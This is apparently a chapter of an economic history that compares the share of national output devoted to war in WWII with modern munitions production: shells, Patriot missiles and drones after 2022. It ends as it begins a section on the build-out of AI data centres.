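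With these corrections, British military spending was 54 per cent of net product in 1942 and peaked at 57 per cent in 1943. American spending, measured the same way, was 53 per cent in 1943 and peaked at almost the British level, 54 per cent, in 1944.

Carroll's German figure was too low for a different reason. She divided war spending by national product plus net imports, and net imports in 1943 were worth 16 per cent of German income. War spending equal to 76 per cent of a country's own income would then appear as only 66 per cent (76 / 1.16).

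### Counting Lend-Lease once

The remaining error was the double counting of Lend-Lease weapons, which American factories made and British and Soviet soldiers used. The American accounts recorded them as federal spending on national security, and the countries that received them recorded them again in their own military budgets. A tank that Detroit built for Britain therefore raised both the American and the British war shares.

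Harrison replaced the single share with two:

resources used = military spending / national product (for the United States, after subtracting net exports from spending)

resources supplied at home = (military spending − net imports) / national product (for the United States, with no subtraction)

The first measure covers everything a country's war effort used, including imports. The second covers what the country's own economy supplied, including anything other countries used. All figures below are percentages of net national product.

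| | 1938 | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, used | – | 1 | 1 | 13 | 36 | 47 | 47 | – |
| United States, supplied at home | – | 2 | 3 | 14 | 40 | 53 | 54 | 44 |
| Britain, used | 7 | 16 | 48 | 55 | 54 | 57 | 56 | 47 |
| Britain, supplied at home | 2 | 8 | 31 | 41 | 43 | 47 | 47 | 36 |
| Soviet Union, used | – | – | 20 | – | 75 | 76 | 69 | – |
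| Soviet Union, supplied at home | – | – | 20 | – | 66 | 58 | 52 | – |
| Germany, used | 17 | 25 | 44 | 56 | 69 | 76 | – | – |
| Germany, supplied at home | 18 | 24 | 36 | 44 | 52 | 60 | – | – |

Britain's peak was higher than that of the United States on the first measure, at 57 per cent against 47, but lower on the second, at 47 per cent against 54. The first measure is better for studying how much a government was willing to devote to its forces, and the second how far it shifted its own economy.

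The second measure understates Britain's effort because it subtracts all net imports, including food that the country would have bought in peacetime. In 1938 Britain spent 7 per cent of its income on defence, but subtracting net imports worth 5 per cent leaves only 2 per cent supplied at home. Britain paid for some of those imports with income from its overseas investments, so it makes little sense to treat them as outside help for rearmament. Harrison describes the second measure as a lower bound for Britain. If we subtract only the net imports above the 1938 level, the British figure for 1943 is 52 per cent, almost the same as the American one.

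Measured by workers instead of money, Britain is again clearly ahead of the United States. In 1943 the armed forces and the industries most closely tied to the war employed 45 per cent of British workers, compared with 35 per cent of Americans, 38 per cent of Germans and 54 per cent of Soviet workers. Harrison attributes the lower American share to very productive arms factories, where each worker accounted for more output. Another possibility is that the American government paid high prices for its weapons, which would raise the share of income spent on war without employing more people.

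### How fast the shares rose

The American share supplied at home rose from 3 per cent in 1940 to 40 per cent in 1942, doubling on average every six to seven months. But a share that starts at 3 per cent can double only five times before it reaches the whole of national income, so the rise in percentage points is a better guide to speed. The next table gives the largest rise over any two years for which the table above has figures.

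| Largest two-year rise, percentage points | Resources used | Resources supplied at home |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 55 (1940–42) | 46 (1940–42) |
| United States | 35 (1940–42) | 39 (1941–43) |
| Britain | 41 (1938–40) | 33 (1939–41) |
| Germany | 31 (1939–41) | 20 (1939–41) |

Britain put resources into its war effort faster than the United States did, but was slower to supply them from its own economy. The Soviet Union was fastest on both measures. Harrison doubts it could have kept up its 1942 domestic effort for more than a year, so a high share is poor evidence of what a country can sustain.

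Harrison's 1998 survey revises the Soviet two-year rise to 44 percentage points and adds rises of 43 points for Japan and 15 for Italy. Japan's rise came only in 1942–44, shortly before its economy collapsed. The survey's table also shows Britain at 55 per cent in 1943 and the United States at 42 per cent. Comparing these two figures repeats part of Carroll's mistake, because the US figure is a share of gross product and the British figure is a share of net expenditure.

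The American share rose earlier than American weapons output because it includes soldiers' pay and factory construction, which come before most of the weapons. A straight line between mid-years, the method also used for munitions output, puts the share at half its 1944 level at the beginning of January 1942. That was 19 to 20 months after Roosevelt's call for 50,000 aircraft, compared with 26 months for munitions output.

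### When national income changes too

The share of income spent on war can rise or fall because income changes. Adjusting for the growth of American output moves the halfway point of American war spending from early January to mid-February 1942.

Soviet national income fell when Germany invaded, so the share spent on war rose faster than the volume of resources going to it. On Harrison's later figures, the share rose 3.6-fold between 1940 and 1942, from 17 to 61 per cent, but real output fell by about a third, so the volume rose only 2.4-fold. By 1944 the share had dropped to 53 per cent, but the economy had recovered so much that the volume was about 15 per cent higher than in 1942.

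Harrison finds, by a similar calculation, that growth supplied about two-thirds of the rise in American war spending and just over half of the rise in British spending. The lower of the two earlier estimates of American growth implied nearly nine-tenths. The growth rate is the same in both American calculations, so most of the difference comes from measuring the war share against net instead of gross product.

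### Prices that governments set

Calculating the share of income spent on war means adding weapons to food and clothing at their prices, but in wartime the prices of weapons and civilian goods have little in common. Kuznets (1945), in *National Product, 1939-1943*, argued that the government does not choose between butter and machine guns as a shopper chooses between bread and cake. The government bought weapons on very different terms from those in civilian markets, and many of the weapons of 1943 had not existed in 1939, so nobody could construct a direct price index covering both years.

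He therefore tried to value war output at the prices it would have fetched in 1939 if mature industries had made it without wartime haste and waste. He first measured how prices had changed for resources that both civilian and war production used, such as labour. He could not directly observe how efficiently arms factories used those resources compared with civilian factories, so he published results for three different assumptions.

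Before these adjustments, his figures put net war output at $79.5 billion in 1943, or 48 per cent of net national product. If war goods cost 20 per cent more than comparable peacetime goods would have, valuing them at the lower price would reduce war output to about $66 billion and the war share to 43 per cent.

Errors in civilian prices can have the opposite effect and understate the war share. Official indices didn't fully reflect lower quality, black-market prices or the loss of discounts. If consumers received 10 per cent less than the figures show, the war share in 1943 would be 50 per cent instead of 48. The two errors partly offset each other, but nobody knows their exact sizes. Harrison thought the American distortion was small, because the war share in 1944 was 42 per cent at current prices and 40 per cent at 1939 prices. That comparison is reassuring only if the 1939 prices of the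 weapons are reliable, and Kuznets doubted that they were.

Higgs (2009), in *Wartime Prosperity?*, rejects the usual view that the war made Americans prosperous. He argues that the United States had a command economy during the war, so some of the standard figures are inaccurate and others measure the wrong thing. The higher estimate given earlier for growth in real output between 1939 and 1944 was 93 per cent, but a series that Kuznets refined after the war shows only 36 per cent, partly because it corrects for overpriced weapons and leaves out soldiers' pay and food. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, American civilians gave up more than the usual account suggests. Even Price Fishback, who accepts in his chapter in Broadberry and Harrison that real GDP rose by 72 per cent between 1940 and 1945, says that consumption did not grow.

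Soviet prices moved much further apart, which can change the war share even when production stays the same. For example, a hypothetical economy produces 10 tanks at $10 each and 100 tons of grain at $1 a ton, so tanks account for half its output. If the price of a tank falls to $5 and the price of grain rises to $4 a ton, the same 10 tanks are worth $50 out of $450, and the war share falls to 11 per cent.

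Something similar happened in the Soviet Union between 1940 and 1944, when consumer prices rose nearly twelvefold relative to munitions prices. Harrison (1989), in *Soviet National Income and the Burden of Defence, 1937 and 1940-1944*, calculated that the country used more than 90 per cent of its national income for the war in 1944 at 1937 prices, but less than 30 per cent at current prices. For 1943 the constant-price figure was 101 per cent. He considered both series meaningless. The constant-price series left almost nothing for civilians, although they were clearly still consuming food, and the current-price series greatly understated the war's burden because food prices on the open market had soared. His 1988 article had assumed that such price effects would be small, as they seemed to be in the United States, but he now wrote that this assumption "could not have been more misleading".

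### Why richer countries could spend a larger share

A poor country cannot spend half its income on war if most of its people need nearly all of theirs to survive. In 1913 Britain had 46 million people with an average income of nearly $5,000, at 1990 prices. Its colonies, excluding self-governing dominions such as Canada, had 380 million people with an average income of less than $700. The two populations had similar total incomes. If survival costs $500 a head, a figure chosen only for illustration, Britain could in principle spend about 90 per cent of its income on war, but the colonies could spend less than 30 per cent.

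Harrison (2004) explains in *Why the Rich Won* that subsistence farming also makes a country's income hard for its government to draw on. Peasants sold food mainly to buy cloth, tools and other manufactured goods. When war came, factories in poorer countries switched to supplying the army and had little left to sell to the countryside, so peasants kept more of their food. Governments often made this worse by paying low fixed prices for grain. Russian towns ran short of food in the First World War, although the country still had enough. British and American farmers, by contrast, received higher prices and grew more.

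To test how much income mattered, he compared 14 cases from the two world wars. For each, he measured how much the share of GDP going to the government or the military rose in the first full year of fighting. His preferred equation is:

rise in share = −2.10 + 0.279 × ln(income per head) − 0.027 (if Second World War) − 0.177 (if overseas) + 0.316 (if Soviet Union)

Here income per head is the pre-war figure in 1990 dollars, ln is the natural logarithm, and a result of 0.1 means 10 percentage points. "Overseas" means separated from the main fighting by an ocean, as Canada, Australia and the United States were. Doubling pre-war income per head adds 19 percentage points to the expected rise (0.279 × ln 2). For Britain in 1940, with an income of about $6,000 a head, the equation gives a rise of 30 points, and the actual rise was 29.

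The equation explains more than four-fifths of the variation between the cases, but much of that fit comes from a term that applies only to the Soviet Union. Such a term fits the Soviet result almost perfectly, whatever caused it. Without the term, the equation would predict a Soviet rise of about 1 percentage point in 1942, when the actual rise was 33. A version with no Soviet term explains only 43 per cent of the variation, and income per head is no longer statistically significant. The result therefore depends on accepting that the Soviet Union was a special case.

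Harrison has a good reason for treating it as one. Stalin had forced the peasants onto collective farms, partly so that they could not withhold food in another war. Russian peasants had fed themselves first during the First World War, but in the Second the state fed soldiers and war workers first and left the peasants whatever remained. The Soviet Union could therefore spend as large a share of its income on the war as much richer countries did, though the people who grew the food suffered terribly.

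He also tested how well income per head explained the change in total output during each war, using 20 cases. Pre-war income and which war it was together explain about three-fifths of the variation. But the richest countries in the sample were often far from the fighting, and income is no longer statistically significant once the equation includes distance. Some of the advantage he attributes to wealth may therefore have come from not being invaded or blockaded.

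### War shares in 2025

The figures that SIPRI (2026) published in April include one country with a war share comparable to those of the 1940s.

| | Military spending in 2025, $ billion | Share of GDP in 2025, % | Share of GDP in 2016, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 84.1 | 40 | 3.7 |
| Russia | 190 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| United States | 954 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| China | 336 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

These are shares of gross product, so they are not directly comparable with Harrison's net figures. If net product were a fifth smaller than gross, as in the wartime United States, Ukraine's 40 per cent would become 50, close to Britain's 48 per cent in 1940. The American share is about the same as in 1940, although the country now has large forces and much equipment that it did not have then.

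Foreign aid complicates the Ukrainian figure, as it did the British one. Ukraine's partners provided $52.2 billion in budget support in 2025, about a quarter of the country's GDP. Subtracting this from military spending leaves about 15 per cent of GDP that Ukraine financed itself. This is only a rough equivalent of Harrison's second measure, since he subtracted net imports of goods and services, not budget support. The first measure is also incomplete, because SIPRI excludes the value of weapons that other countries donated from their stocks.

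American military spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, mainly because the United States sharply cut its financial military aid to other countries, which is included in the total. The fall is therefore poor evidence that the country was reducing its own forces. The Russian figure is an estimate, since about 79 per cent of the national defence budget is now secret. Lorenzo Scarazzato, a SIPRI researcher quoted in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukraine ranks among the world leaders*, expects Russian and Ukrainian spending to keep rising in 2026 if the war continues.

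China's military spending as a share of GDP is useless for measuring the speed of its build-up. The spending rose by 62 per cent in real terms between 2016 and 2025, but the share did not change because the economy grew at about the same rate. The same problem affects any share of GDP, including the share that companies invest in AI.

Dollar totals also need to be adjusted for purchasing power, or what the money can buy in each country. SIPRI converts spending at market exchange rates, but a dollar's worth of yuan may buy more in China than a dollar buys in the United States, especially when spent on soldiers or food. At market rates, the United States spends 2.8 times as much as China. If each dollar of Chinese spending bought as much as $1.50 does in the United States, the ratio would fall to 1.9. China's war share would still be 1.7 per cent, because the adjustment multiplies its military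 spending and its GDP by the same factor.

That factor may be wrong for weapons, which don't necessarily cost less where food and labour do. In 1943 the Soviet Union spent 3.3 times as much on munitions as on military pay, slightly more than the American ratio of 3.0. But at American prices, Harrison found, it produced only $1,300 worth of munitions for each member of its forces, compared with $4,200 in the United States. Soviet weapons were expensive in roubles and conscripts were cheap, so a single conversion rate would have overstated the weapons or understated the soldiers. Similarly, SIPRI reports that sanctions have forced Russia to find new suppliers of imported components, some of which charge more. An adjustment based on Russian consumer prices would therefore probably exaggerate how many it can buy.

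### What the same share buys in 1942 and now

In 1942 the United States spent 31 per cent of its gross product on the war, or 40 per cent of its net product. According to Harrison's survey, its factories and shipyards made 27,000 tanks and self-propelled guns, 24,900 combat aircraft, 188,000 guns and 1,854 major naval vessels that year. Ukraine's share in 2025 was at least as high, but its total military spending was only about six times what the United States set aside that year for Virginia-class submarines.

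In 2025, 31 per cent of US GDP would have been about $9.5 trillion, ten times actual military spending. The United States could not have used that money to build ten times as many submarines within the year, because it lacked the shipyards and trained workers. Much of the extra money would have gone into higher prices or new plants. Spending in 1942 produced so many weapons partly because the country had already been building and converting factories for about a year and a half.

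Governments also divide the money differently. In 1942 the United States spent 3.9 times as much on munitions as on military pay, and Britain 2.7 times as much. In 2025, according to SIPRI, France spent $21.1 billion of its $68 billion total on equipment, or 31 per cent. Russia has been buying large numbers of cheaper weapons, especially drones, partly to make up for the more expensive equipment it has lost. Its spending therefore buys more units than it would if it replaced every lost aircraft and armoured vehicle like for like.

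## Shells, missiles and drones since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and European countries set out to make far more weapons without going to war themselves. The 155 mm artillery shell is the easiest of these weapons to compare with those made in earlier wars because it has changed little since the 1940s. It is a steel body about two feet tall, filled with explosive. The munitions tables of 1944 list nothing comparable to the Patriot PAC-3 MSE, a guided missile that shoots down aircraft and other missiles, or to the small drones that Ukrainian workshops assemble in enormous numbers.

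### Shell output and its targets

The United States made about 14,000 shells a month before the invasion and 36,000 in March 2026. Both figures come from the Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026), an official audit that Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, describes in detail. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

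*Rebuilding U.S. Inventories*, written in early 2023 by Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives a much lower starting level of 3,250 shells a month. If that is right, output grew 11-fold in just over three years, doubling every 11 months. If output started at 14,000 a month in February 2022, it grew 2.6-fold in 49 months, an annual multiplier of 1.26 and a doubling time of 36 months. The higher starting level is more credible, because Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month* reports that output doubled in 2023 to more than 28,000 a month, which implies about 14,000 in 2022. Cancian took his rates from budget documents, so he may have counted only the shells the Army had been buying for itself.

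The Army kept raising its targets, as the dates and figures in CSIS and The Defense Post's *US Army Q4 Plan to Produce 100,000 Artillery Shells Delayed* show.

| Target, shells a month | Date of target | Deadline | Output around the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | By early 2023 | Spring 2023 | Over 28,000 (2023) |
| 40,000 | By early 2023 | 2025 | 40,000 |
| 60,000 | Early 2024 | October 2024 | 40,000 |
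| 75,000 | Early 2024 | April 2025 | 40,000 |
| 100,000 | Early 2024 | October 2025 | 36,000–40,000 |
| 100,000 | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | 36,000 |

The programme succeeded by the standards of early 2023, since output reached 40,000 rounds a month before 2025 began, but it failed by those of 2024. Defense Daily's *DoD On Track To Build 100,000 155mm Artillery Rounds Per Month* records the Pentagon's acquisition chief announcing 100,000 a month for 2025, shortly after the Army had spoken of 80,000.

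Output also grew less steadily than the average rate suggests. *Army's 155mm production rate stalls, 100,000 per month mark delayed* (Minadeo, 2025) found that in July 2025 the Army was still making 40,000 shells a month, the rate it had announced nearly a year before. Output had therefore risen by about half each year until the summer of 2024 and then levelled off at two-fifths of the target. In June 2025 the Army's head of armaments expected the Army to reach 100,000 a month a few months late, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). The later figure of 36,000 may reflect a difference in how the Army and the auditors counted shells rather than a fall in output.

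Even the target was low compared with the number of shells Ukraine was firing. Cancian estimated that Ukraine fired about 143,000 of these shells a month in late 2022, four times what the United States was making in March 2026. The target was also low by historical standards. In October 1918, eighteen months after entering the First World War, the United States made over three million shells of all calibres, many of them smaller than 155 mm. Eighteen months after the invasion of Ukraine, it was making 155 mm shells at a rate of roughly 28,000 a month.

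### Which stage held the shells back

Each U.S. Army shell passes through several plants. The Army's *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production* describes steel travelling from Ohio to Scranton and Wilkes-Barre in Pennsylvania, where two plants turn 2,000-pound rods into shell bodies. A plant in Iowa fills and seals the bodies. The propellant and charges come mostly from Virginia and Tennessee. The slowest stage limits total output, just as the lack of a single part left American guns unfinished in 1918.

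The Inspector General called metal parts "the limiting factor" for reaching 100,000 (quoted in Army Times, 2026). Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the figures for each plant.

| Plant making shell bodies | Planned, a month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
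| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

The supply of shell bodies clearly limits the Army's ability to reach its target, but it doesn't fully explain output in March, when the plants made 46,000 bodies and the Army finished only 36,000 shells. Some of the gap may be bodies in transit or waiting to be filled. But the Inspector General also found that the Army had missed its goal for filling and packing, so those steps may have been a second bottleneck, almost as tight as the first.

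The Mesquite plant was the largest failure. The Army gave General Dynamics the contract in November 2022, and the plant opened eighteen months later, in May 2024. By March 2026, forty months after the contract, it had cost the Army $469 million and had not made one usable part. The contractor had bought machinery designed for the M107, an older 155 mm shell, and tried to adapt it to the M795, which is slightly longer and heavier. Officials knew the process was unproven but accepted it because the machines were available and they expected adapting them to be quicker than ordering new ones.

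Shells should not be treated as the same product in every era. The M107 and M795 look almost identical in a table of output, but the difference between them was enough to make a factory fail. The Enfield plants of 1917, by contrast, changed models in four months, using machinery that was already making rifles. Production of even a simple product can start slowly if nobody has made it on those machines before.

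The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 need the same check on each stage. Altman reports that the Army expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but without Mesquite the supply of shell bodies will be only 71,000 a month, even if every other plant meets its plan. The Army now proposes to get another 20,000 from Mesquite and 9,000 from new sources that should be ready by December 2028. That would bring the supply to 100,000 a month, 82 months after the invasion, and filling capacity would still exceed it by 40%. The Inspector General was not convinced that Mesquite would produce its 20,000. General Dynamics is replacing the machinery there partly with its own money, and Brent Ingraham, the Army's head of acquisition, has said the line is mainly for foreign customers.

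In Europe, people confused capacity with deliveries. In March 2023 the European Union's governments promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, and by the deadline they had sent about half. Yet in January 2024 the European Commission had put European capacity at a million a year, rising to two million by the end of 2025. Two million a year would be about 167,000 a month, well above the American target. But that figure is what plants could make, and some of them were filling orders for other countries.

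### An interceptor and its suppliers

Lockheed Martin delivered 620 PAC-3 MSE missiles in 2025, over 20 per cent more than in 2024. In January 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced an agreement with the Pentagon to raise annual capacity from about 600 to 2,000. The agreement lasts seven years, but that is not the deadline for the increase. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the company's chief executive expects to reach 2,000 a year by the end of 2030, five years after the agreement. In July the government awarded the company a seven-year contract that Lockheed Martin (2026) values at up to $58.62 billion.

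Going from 620 to 2,000 in five years requires an annual multiplier of 1.26, or a doubling time of about 35 months. That is almost exactly the average growth rate of shell production from 2022 to 2026, which is widely considered disappointing. The plan may still be ambitious, because a missile is much more complicated than a shell. It is also a plan for capacity, and output could rise later or not at all.

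It is unclear how much of that capacity already exists. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, by Cancian and Chris Park, gives 2,000 a year as the surge rate "with existing tooling and facilities", but Lockheed is investing $8 to $9 billion across its munitions plants and has broken ground on a new building for the PAC-3. The budget documents define the surge rate as output from multiple shifts with "extant or prior year tooling". That may include tools the government has paid for that are not yet installed, like those on order in the invented armoured-car factory.

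Each interceptor also needs a seeker, the sensor in its nose that finds the target, which Boeing makes. Lockheed placed a $14.7 billion order with Boeing to triple seeker output in October 2026, nine months after the framework agreement (Singsit, 2026, *Boeing nets $14.7bn contract to triple PAC-3 MSE seeker output*). If seeker output had stayed at the old rate, a larger assembly plant in Arkansas would have produced no more missiles.

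Manufacturers can deliver some parts much faster. In September Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that GM Defense, a branch of the car maker General Motors, had delivered its first PAC-3 components in less than a month. This is the nearest modern parallel to the car makers of 1942, and it's good evidence that an experienced manufacturer can take on a suitable part quickly, but it tells us little about how long a whole missile takes. The announcement may also understate the time taken, because a company publicizing a first delivery has an incentive to count from a late start date.

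### Why some missile lines grew and others did not

Among four American weapons sent to Ukraine, the simpler ones tended to be harder to make in larger numbers, contrary to what complexity alone would predict. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) compared the four: the Stinger (a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile), the Javelin (a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile), the GMLRS guided rocket and the PAC-3 MSE.

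| Weapon | American orders before the invasion | Production, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger | None for 18 years | New missiles not due until mid-2026 |
| Javelin | Line barely active | Up 14% |
| GMLRS | Over 26,000, with foreign orders, 2017–21 | Up 40% |
| PAC-3 MSE | Over 1,000, 2015–21 | More than doubled |

The Pentagon ordered new Stingers in May 2022, within 20 days of getting the money, and at first expected production to resume in 2023. But some parts of the seeker were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign it. Workers assemble the missile by hand, and most of those who knew how had retired. The wait from contract to delivery grew to about four years. Cancian had thought in early 2023 that the line was "apparently warm", since foreign customers were still buying a few missiles. Loidolt found that the programme had stopped and restarted seven times to fill such orders, and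 that the customers had often supplied the rare parts themselves. A production line can therefore be recorded as active even though it has lost most of what it needs to increase output.

How fast PAC-3 production grew depends on the starting date, as it did with Speer. Output doubled in the two years after the invasion, but Lockheed was already planning to reach 500 a year, and it had begun expanding the factory in 2019 and finished in late 2022. Counted from 2019, the doubling took about five years.

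Loidolt concludes that orders placed before the crisis, not money spent during it, explain which weapons' production surged. His evidence is convincing for the Stinger but weaker for the general rule, because he has only four cases, which he says are neither a random sample nor perfectly comparable. The Army may also have kept buying the PAC-3 because it was modern and in demand, and a modern missile is less likely to need parts that nobody makes any more. Still, the finding fits the American aircraft industry of 1940, which had a head start from British and French orders.

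Loidolt cites a study from the 2010s of 35 important munitions, in which 98 per cent of the critical components made by suppliers below the main contractors had only one source each. Rocket motors are a particular problem because they are used almost only in missiles. By one estimate, 1,000 lower-level suppliers provide materials and parts for these motors. When Javelin's motor maker had trouble with its own suppliers, the Army could not simply buy from someone else, and the missile's maximum production rate fell after the invasion.

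After an exercise in 1982, the Defense Department concluded that a six-month industrial surge would barely increase production, for much the same reasons.

### Replacement time

Replacement time is a measure that defence analysts use when a war has emptied the stores. In its simplest form:

replacement time in years = stock used / yearly output

The 39-day American campaign against Iran in 2026 used 1,060 to 1,430 Patriot missiles, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years*. JINSA (2026), an American security think tank, puts the number at about 1,200, or 52 per cent of the pre-war stock. At least four yearly output figures could reasonably be used to convert 1,200 missiles into years of production.

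| Yearly additions to American stocks | Number | Years to replace 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Average American purchases over the last decade | 225 | 5.3 |
| Half of current output, with allies getting the rest | 325 | 3.7 |
| All current output | 650 | 1.8 |
| All output at the planned capacity | 2,000 | 0.6 |

The answer ranges from seven months to more than five years, and most of the difference comes from who gets the missiles and when the new capacity is ready. The formula also omits the manufacturing lead time, from contract to first delivery, so Cancian adds it. For Excalibur, a guided 155 mm shell, the United States had given Ukraine about 5,200 and was making roughly 1,000 a year. Replacing them at that rate would take 5.2 years, and a typical lead time of two years brings the total to about seven, which is Cancian's estimate.

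For the Patriot, Cancian and Park base their estimate on orders instead. Earlier purchases were too small to refill stocks, so the United States has to wait for the 3,203 missiles in the 2027 budget request, the first of which are due in May 2029. As a rough calculation, if 225 missiles a year arrive for the three years from May 2026, the total is 675 and stocks are still 525 short. At 2,000 a year, the large order would fill that gap in about three months, by the summer of 2029. If allies took half, it would take about six months. This result agrees with Cancian and Park's estimate of three years or more, but it depends on Lockheed getting close to its planned capacity before the end of 2030.

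Most of the time needed to fill a missile order is lead time, the period between the contract and the first delivery. For the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, CSIS allows six months to sign a contract after the financial year begins, 36 months to the first delivery and another 11 to the last. The whole order takes 53 months, longer than the United States needed to go from Roosevelt's call for 50,000 aircraft to its peak munitions output. Lead times include more than the time it takes to build one missile. They lengthen when orders exceed capacity or when a firm is serving other customers first, so many of those months may be spent in a queue.

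Cancian has since told Task & Purpose, in *It could take the US military 3 years to restock*, that the government could shorten the wait by sending all new Patriots to American forces and making allies wait longer. That would reduce the American replacement time without increasing production. Replacement time is therefore a poor measure of industrial speed, though it is a useful measure of vulnerability. It also covers only the return to the pre-war stock, and military planners wanted a larger stock than that before the war began.

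Replacing weapons can take years even when factories add shifts. Before the invasion of Ukraine, Cancian, Saxton and colleagues calculated that moving from normal to surge production would cut the average replacement time for major American weapons programmes from 14.4 years to 8.7.

The simple formula is more informative for ordinary shells, because the United States keeps few of the numbers secret. It has drawn down its stocks by more than 3.6 million shells since the invasion. Replacing them would take over eight years at 36,000 a month, or three years at the target rate, even if no shells were fired in training.

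### Drones and the trouble with counting them

The typical small drone in Ukraine has four motors, a battery, a camera and a radio, and its pilot steers it into a target by watching the video. Hundreds of Ukrainian firms assemble these drones, many in workshops, using parts largely from China. A workshop doesn't need a forging press and can double its output by adding benches and hiring people. If a missile hits one workshop, the others continue working.

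Ukraine's official drone figures grew very quickly, but they mix promises, capacity, contracts and purchases. In December 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky promised a million drones for the following year. In October 2024 he put Ukraine's capacity at four million a year, with contracts for 1.5 million. The defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Dividing the 2025 plan by the 2024 purchases gives an annual multiplier of 3, close to the American munitions multiplier for 1941, but this compares a plan with a result. Dividing the capacity by the original promise gives 4, which is not a growth rate because both figures are for 2024. The gap between capacity and contracts suggests that lack of money limited Ukrainian output in 2024 more than lack of production capacity did. Earlier growth rates are even less useful, since Ukraine made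 very few of these drones when the war began.

Imported parts also make it hard to say which country's industry has grown. Chinese factories were already making motors, batteries and cameras in huge numbers for civilian buyers, so Ukraine could expand assembly many times over while its suppliers grew much less. American arms factories in the Second World War also drew on an existing industry, steel, but it was in the same country. A count of finished drones includes the contribution of foreign components, and Chinese export restrictions could reduce production within weeks.

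The effectiveness of each drone also changes over time. Russian jamming can make a radio-controlled model useless in a few months, so makers change frequencies, improve the software or replace the radio link with a long fibre-optic cable. Suppose a workshop makes 1,000 radio drones in January and 300 hit a target. By June it makes 2,000, but jamming has spread and only 200 hit. It switches to fibre-optic drones, which take longer to build, and in September it makes 1,200, of which 480 hit. Production was therefore highest in June, when the fewest drones hit a target.

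A price-weighted index handles this badly because the September model had no price in January. If the workshop makes both designs for a month or so, a statistician can link them using their relative prices in that month. Repeating this with each new design gives a chained index. That index would still miss what matters most, the cable's value when the enemy is jamming radios, because the relative price reflects only what the cable costs to add. British planners had the same difficulty when factories changed from one bomber to another, but only every few years.

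In American plans for cheap weapons, the number of drones depends heavily on what counts as a drone. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* describes a $1.1 billion programme, launched in December 2025, to field some 340,000 small drones by the end of 2027, at about $3,200 each. The same money would buy only 20,000 LUCAS drones, American copies of Iran's Shahed attack drone that cost $55,000 each and fly 500 miles. Either total can be compared with a year's output of 620 Patriot missiles only by price or by use.

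The cheaper designs may nevertheless be faster to produce. Anduril signed an agreement in May 2026 for a ground-launched cruise missile and expects to deliver the first 1,000 in 2027, while a Tomahawk takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. The cheaper missile's designers planned for quick production from the start and gave up some performance to get it. But Anduril has only promised these dates, and even if it meets them, the shell programme met its early targets too.

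### Orders and priorities

Firms build capacity when they expect someone to pay for its output. Cancian told Federal News Network (2026) that missile makers fear building plants and then losing the contracts two years later. The Pentagon bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year over the past decade, so Raytheon, which makes them, has recently produced fewer than 200 a year, although it aims for a capacity of more than 1,000. When orders are this small, low output reflects budgets and is weak evidence of how fast the factory could work.

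The agreements of 2026 are meant to give firms more certainty, but Congress still has to provide the money. CSIS calculates that 92 per cent of the PAC-3s in the 2027 request depended on a separate spending bill that might not pass. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned that the Pentagon had no overall plan connecting munitions production and funding to what the forces need (Peck 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*). Robert Nathan and his colleagues at the War Production Board made a similar complaint in 1942, when there was too much money and the targets were too high.

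All these American figures describe what Loidolt calls a surge, a temporary rise in production that leaves the civilian economy alone. In 2025 the United States spent a far smaller share of its GDP on its military than it had in 1944. No American agency was closing car lines to free workers for shell plants or directing scarce parts away from civilian buyers on the scale of the 1940s. The 36-month doubling time for shells is therefore a fair estimate of how fast a rich country expands production when it is not fighting the war itself, but it is not a limit on what the same country could do if it mobilized fully.

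Full mobilization would help with some delays more than others. A government could bring in workers, guarantee orders and put American forces ahead of foreign customers. It could not bring back the retired people who knew how to assemble a Stinger, but it might train replacements sooner. At Mesquite, the Army chose only to adapt old machinery because it expected this to be faster than ordering new M795 machinery. A government in a greater hurry could have ordered the new machinery in 2022 as well, and accepted the waste if both had worked.

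## AI data centres: a fast build-out in peacetime

American technology companies were expanding their data centres much faster than the US Army was expanding shell production, which was missing its targets. A data centre is one or more buildings full of computer servers, with the power and cooling equipment they need. The companies are building in peacetime and mostly with private money, so their record shows how fast an industry can grow when buyers have plenty to spend but no government has taken charge.

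Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast much of this in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He called the build-out an industrial mobilization and compared its cost with the costs of railways and wars.

### The forecasts of June 2024

His chapter on industry, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, forecasts the world's total investment in AI and the size of the largest training cluster, a set of linked chips that trains one AI model. He measures cluster size in H100s, the leading AI chip of the time.

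| | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster, H100 equivalents | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Power of that cluster, gigawatts (GW) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of that cluster | billions | tens of billions | hundreds of billions | over $1 trillion |
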